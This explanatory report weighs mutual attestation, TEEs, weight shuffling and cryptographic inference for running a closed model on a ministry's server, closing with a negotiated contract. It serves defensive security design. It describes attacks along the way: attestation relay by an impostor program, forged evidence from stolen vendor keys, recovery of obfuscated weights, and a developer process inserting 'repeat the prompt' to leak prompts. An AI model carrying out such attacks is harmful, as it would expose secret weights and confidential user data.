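The ministry's check doesn't protect its papers unless they go to the CVM it checked. Suppose the contractor runs an impostor program beside the real CVM. When the gateway requests evidence, the impostor forwards the challenge to the CVM and returns the CVM's genuine reply. If the gateway then opens an ordinary encrypted session with whatever program answers at that address, it sends the papers to the impostor. The impostor copies each paper, passes it to the real model and returns the real summary. Because the summaries are correct and the developer's weights are safe, neither the staff nor the developer notices anything.

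Pattern Labs and Anthropic prevent this by having the user encrypt data with the public key in the signed evidence, just as the key-release service seals the model's key. They also describe an alternative in which the user encrypts data through a key-management service that lets only the attested program decrypt it. In that case, the ministry would run a key-release service for its papers, much as the developer does for its weights.

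The contractor could also start two copies of the approved program. The first receives the developer's weights, and the second loads a different model. Both copies have the same software measurement, so a ministry that checked only the measurement could end up using a model it had never tested. The weights' hash in step 5 reveals the substitution. The two sides can also compare the public keys they received, which will match only if they checked the same copy. Each restart creates new keys, so the ministry has to repeat its check after each one.

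### The case for mutual attestation

The strongest argument for this arrangement is that the developer and the ministry can each check where their secret is going before releasing it. Otherwise, the developer would have to hand over readable weights or the ministry would have to hand over its papers. If the developer alters the program, the ministry's gateway blocks the papers from being sent, and if the contractor alters it, the developer withholds the key.

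The two sides also don't need to show each other all their code. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, checking evidence against agreed rules replaces direct trust in whoever runs the machine.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a data owner who can audit the program doesn't have to take the developer's word for what happens to the data. They suggest making the code either open source or jointly owned by the model owner and the service provider. In a cloud, the customer is neither of these, so joint ownership wouldn't give the customer access to the code. The ministry runs its own server, which makes it the service provider, so joint ownership would give it access without making the code public.

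The method also adds little overhead and is already in commercial use. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks in which running inside a TEE adds less than 7% overhead. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's confidential service on Azure publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the standing instructions. The paper adapts this idea to closed models that help judge applications for public grants.

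### Testing it against each concern

The table assumes that the chips and their firmware work as designed.

| Concern | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators read the weights | Solved | The key goes only to a CVM whose memory they can't read |
| Someone takes the weights physically | Untouched | A device that reads the memory traffic doesn't change the evidence |
| The program logs data | Solved if a reviewer the ministry trusts has read the program and matched it to the measurement | A program that logs everything can pass attestation |
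| The program sends data out | Solved on the same condition | A closed network also solves this, without attestation |
| Someone swaps the model | Solved if the evidence includes the weights' hash | Many models can run under one software measurement |
| Someone stops the model | Untouched | Either side can still refuse, and anyone can cut the power |

Mutual attestation fully resolves only the developer's concern, and only if the assumption about the chips holds. The Fabricked attack on AMD servers showed that this assumption can fail.

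The gap in physical protection matters most for models that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that defines five levels of security for model weights and recommends the top two for such models. Both levels require a TEE with protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD exclude these attacks from the protections they promise for their server chips, so a second check by the recipient can't bring a sealed deployment up to that standard.

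Mutual attestation makes stoppages slightly more likely. If the model needs both sides' checking services and each works on 99.5% of days, both will work on 0.995², or about 99%, of days. The ministry would then lose nearly four days a year instead of two.

The ministry also gains less from its check than a cloud customer would. A cloud customer uses attestation to guard against the company that runs the machine. The ministry runs the machine itself, so its check mainly guards against its own contractor and unannounced changes by the developer.

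### One vendor behind both checks

Both checks depend on the same chip vendor, so having two does not double the protection. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone forges the server's evidence during the contract. If the two sides relied on unrelated evidence, each with that 2% risk, the chance of both being fooled would be 0.02², or 0.04%. Because they rely on the same signature, the chance is 2%, fifty times higher.

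A contractor who extracted the server's attestation key, as in TEE.fail, could make an ordinary computer pose as the CVM. The developer would then send that computer the key to the weights, and the ministry would send it the papers. *Confidential Prompting* (Li, Gim and Zhong, 2024) accepts that such an attack severely undermines the trust both sides place in the system it presents. It suggests moving to chips without the flaw, which is much easier for a cloud customer than for a ministry that has bought its server.

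The ministry has evidence that doesn't come from the vendor. It knows which room the server is in, and it can run a cable directly from the gateway to that server and inspect its whole length. The developer is in another country and would have to send someone or rely on an inspector, so the shared vendor is a more serious problem for the developer.

### A hash the recipient can't interpret

If the ministry approves a hash only because the developer supplied it, a match confirms the program's identity but does not show how the program treats the papers.

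A source review helps only if the ministry can match the code it reviewed to the running program. Where a reproducible build isn't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest comparing the compiled program with its source code using tools such as BinDiff. This takes more skill than comparing two hashes, but a ministry with a good security agency could probably do it.

Ghosn and colleagues built Tyche, a system that reduces how much the recipient has to understand. A small program called a monitor controls which memory, processor cores and devices every other program can reach. The ministry could run the developer's closed program in a compartment inside the ministry's own compartment, so that it could pass its answers only to the ministry's software. The monitor signs a report showing what the compartments share. The ministry would then have to understand the monitor and its own software,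 but not the developer's program.

In a test with a language model and parties that distrusted one another, Tyche ran 2% slower than ordinary Linux. But it is a research prototype, and its current version doesn't defend against someone who reads the memory chips directly, so a developer couldn't yet rely on it in the ministry's basement.

### Sharing authority over approvals

Mutual attestation requires an agreed measurement, and someone has to decide when it changes. On the ministry's premises, either side can already block a new version, because the ministry can refuse to install it and the developer can refuse to release its key. But the ministry can't keep a version that the developer wants to retire.

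| Arrangement | Who approves a new version | Who withdraws an old one | Who can block whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Developer | Developer | The developer can stop the ministry's model |
| Joint signatures | Both | Both | Either can block an update or a withdrawal |
| Neutral custodian | Custodian | Custodian | The custodian can block both |
| Two of three, with an auditor | Any two | Any two | No one can block alone, but any two can overrule the third |

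Joint signatures are dangerous for the developer, even though they look fair. If someone finds a flaw that exposes the weights, the ministry could refuse to sign the withdrawal and then use the flaw. A custodian avoids that deadlock, but both sides then depend on one company, its staff and the courts of its country.

A threshold arrangement spreads the power more widely. If *k* of *n* parties must agree, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to block a decision. With five parties, that means three refusals if the threshold is three and two if it is four. A higher threshold makes a corrupt approval harder but an urgent fix easier to block. Even a two-of-three threshold is too low for the developer, because the ministry and the auditor could together approve a program that copies the weights to a disk.

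Separate rules for approvals and withdrawals would work better. A new version could need signatures from both the developer and the ministry, while a withdrawal could need the developer's signature and one from either the ministry or the auditor. The ministry then couldn't keep a flawed version in use just by refusing to sign, and the developer would still need another party's agreement to stop the model. The auditor would have to be available at short notice, including at weekends.

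These rules bind the developer only if it can't get around them. If the developer runs the key-release service, it can switch the service off. Shared authority therefore requires someone else to run that service, using software that both sides have reviewed.

Li and colleagues suggest recording the rules in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out agreed steps automatically. The contract could specify the type of hardware, the software versions and the minimum number of participants, and an outside auditor could certify it. This would make it hard to change the rules unnoticed, but the ministry would still need someone to tell it whether the listed software was safe.

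### Splitting the prompt from the model

Other designs try to reduce how much the two sides have to trust the software or the chip. Li and colleagues built Petridish, which keeps the user's prompt away from the developer's program even though both are in the same CVM. Nobody administers this CVM. The developer's own model software can stay closed, but the operating system and other shared software are open source, and both sides check them before sending any secrets.

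The user's process reads the prompt, and the developer's process writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the model computes weighted averages over all the text so far, a step called attention. Petridish divides this calculation in two:

full average = (*w*₁ × prompt average + *w*₂ × answer average) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂)

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the total weights that the model gives to the prompt and to the answer so far. Suppose the weights are 3 and 1, and the averages are 10 and 2. The full average is (3 × 10 + 1 × 2) ÷ 4 = 8, the same result as averaging everything together. The developer's process receives the 10 but not the words in the prompt. In a real model, each average is a long list of numbers.

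The user's process needs the weights to read the prompt, so the shared software blocks its network access to keep it from sending the weights out. The split doesn't change the model's answers.

Petridish assumes that the developer will follow the procedure but may try to learn from whatever data it sees. A malicious developer's process could insert an instruction such as "repeat the prompt", although the user's process might detect this from changes in attention. The developer's process also sees the whole answer. That may be acceptable if the answer is a single word, such as the category of a document. But a summary of a negotiating paper could be almost as secret as the paper itself, so Petridish would give the ministry little protection.

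*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes a different split, in which a confidential virtual machine holds the prompt and the weights stay on the provider's unprotected GPU. In a sealed deployment, the ministry would own that GPU and could read the weights.

### Shuffling the weights

*STIP*, a system that Yuan, Zhang and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, disguises a model's weights in a way that still lets an ordinary server use them. The developer shuffles the rows and columns of the tables of numbers that make up the weights, and matches the shuffles from one layer to the next so that the model's answers don't change. The user knows only the first and last shuffles, which it needs to prepare its input and read the output. A table with 4,096 columns has so many possible orders that guessing the right one is hopeless.

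STIP is designed for three parties: a developer, a server company and a user. It assumes that the developer and the server company don't share secrets. The ministry is both server and user, so it could run the shuffled model without unshuffling it. To address this problem, Yuan and colleagues move a few small operations into a TEE, where they also add fresh random scaling to each request. The developer must then trust a chip in the ministry's basement again, although the TEE contains much less code.

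Shuffling also has known weaknesses. *Hidden No More* describes an attack that, when a model's weights are public, recovers prompts almost perfectly from its intermediate values despite several shuffling defences. Ritual's *Cascade* lists STIP among the three systems the attack broke. This matters little to the ministry because its prompts stay on its own server.

The developer is at greater risk if it built its product from a public model. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) points out that anyone with the original weights can work out STIP's secret shuffle by comparing them with the shuffled ones. Fine-tuning the public model first may not protect it enough. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked several related schemes that shuffle, scale or mask fine-tuned weights. They used the public original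 and a small amount of data to build close substitutes for the protected models. The tested models had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

### Relying on cryptography

Homomorphic encryption would let the ministry send encrypted papers to the developer and receive encrypted summaries. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the developer keeps readable weights on its own server and never sees a readable prompt. Neither side has to trust a chip vendor. The ministry would no longer need a sealed deployment, but its encrypted papers would have to leave the building. Encryption alone doesn't show that the server did the calculation correctly.

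Speeds have improved but are still far from practical. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 21.6 seconds on eight GPUs to process a 128-token prompt, or roughly 100 words, with Llama-3-8B, a small public model. That time covers only reading the prompt, before the model writes the rest of its answer. On a single GPU, the system in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) took about six minutes, 4.51 times faster than an earlier method's 1,651.9 seconds.

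Multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their inputs, so it can hide both the weights and the prompts. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), the first system to run a 7-billion-parameter model this way took about five minutes per token. At that speed, a 300-token summary would take 25 hours. The developer would also have to take part in every answer, so the ministry couldn't disconnect the model.

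Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 cryptographic systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*. The largest model any of the systems had run had 13 billion parameters, while some commercial models have more than a trillion. The reviewers project that a 70-billion-parameter model would take minutes to hours per token. They found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems was directly comparable, so advertised speeds are a poor basis for choosing between them.

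The costs in this table come from different tests and are only a rough guide.

| Design | What the two sides still have to trust | Largest model tested | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petridish | The chips, the shared software, and the developer to follow the procedure | 34 billion parameters | About a fifth of the delay of giving each user a separate copy, but slower than no protection |
| STIP | The developer and server not to collude, or a TEE if the recipient runs the server | 70 billion | 12% more delay in a three-month commercial trial; 9.38% for adding the TEE in a separate test |
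| Homomorphic encryption | The encryption, and the server to calculate correctly | 8 billion | 21.6 seconds to read about 100 words |
| Multiparty computation | Usually, the parties to follow the procedure | 13 billion | About five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model |

For a large model at the ministry, cryptography is too slow, and the faster alternatives still rely on a TEE. The two sides therefore need to negotiate over the risks that attestation doesn't remove.

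### A ministry and a foreign developer reach terms

The trade ministry begins by asking for all the source code, no outside connection and a promise that the developer will never stop the model. The developer wants to keep its code secret, run the key-release service itself and receive a heartbeat every half hour.

The developer and the ministry first agree on the code. The developer won't show the ministry the code of its fast inference engine, because the ministry's government also funds a rival laboratory. It agrees instead to put the engine in a compartment that can communicate only through a small outer program. Two ministry reviewers read the outer program and the code that enforces the compartment. They then build the complete image at the developer's offices, where they can confirm its measurement without taking the engine's code off the premises.

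The connection is harder to settle because the ministry's rules forbid any link to a foreign company. The two sides agree that a neutral auditor from a third country will operate a key service at the ministry, in a separate CVM. The auditor keeps the service offline except when the model needs a key, a precaution Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for particularly risky models. Every 90 days, a ministry official reads a signed status report and hands it to the developer's representative, who gives permission for another 90 days.

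The developer then raises physical theft. It can't stop the ministry's intelligence service from attaching a device to the server, even by contract, so it offers last year's model instead of its best one. The ministry tests that model on 500 old papers, finds the summaries good enough and asks for a lower price.

They sign these terms:

| Subject | Agreed term | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | One measurement, which both sides sign after the review and test build | Both attestation checks |
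| Weights | One hash, which the ministry may keep using for two years | The ministry's check and the contract |
| Papers | No outside connection, and every disk stays until the ministry destroys it | The ministry's own cabling and guards |
| Updates | Both sides sign; the ministry has 30 days to test new weights and seven to test a security fix | The key service |
| Withdrawal | The developer signs with either the ministry or the auditor | The key service |
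| Stolen vendor keys | If a theft could affect this type of chip, the auditor inspects the server within ten days and issues no keys until then | The auditor |
| Physical access | The auditor attends whenever anyone opens the server, and makes two surprise inspections a year | Seals and the contract |
| Theft of the weights | Fixed damages, with arbitration in a third country | The contract |
| Separation | The model keeps running for about six months | Permissions that the auditor holds |

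The developer insists on arbitration because a government can sometimes claim immunity from a foreign court. It also asks the ministry to waive that immunity in writing, and the ministry agrees for this contract only.

The ministry insists on the last term because it doubts that a foreign company would keep issuing permissions during a trade dispute. The developer therefore signs two spare 90-day permissions in advance and gives them to the auditor. If the developer stops renewing the ministry's permission, the auditor dates and releases the spares one after the other, which gives the ministry 180 days to move to another model.
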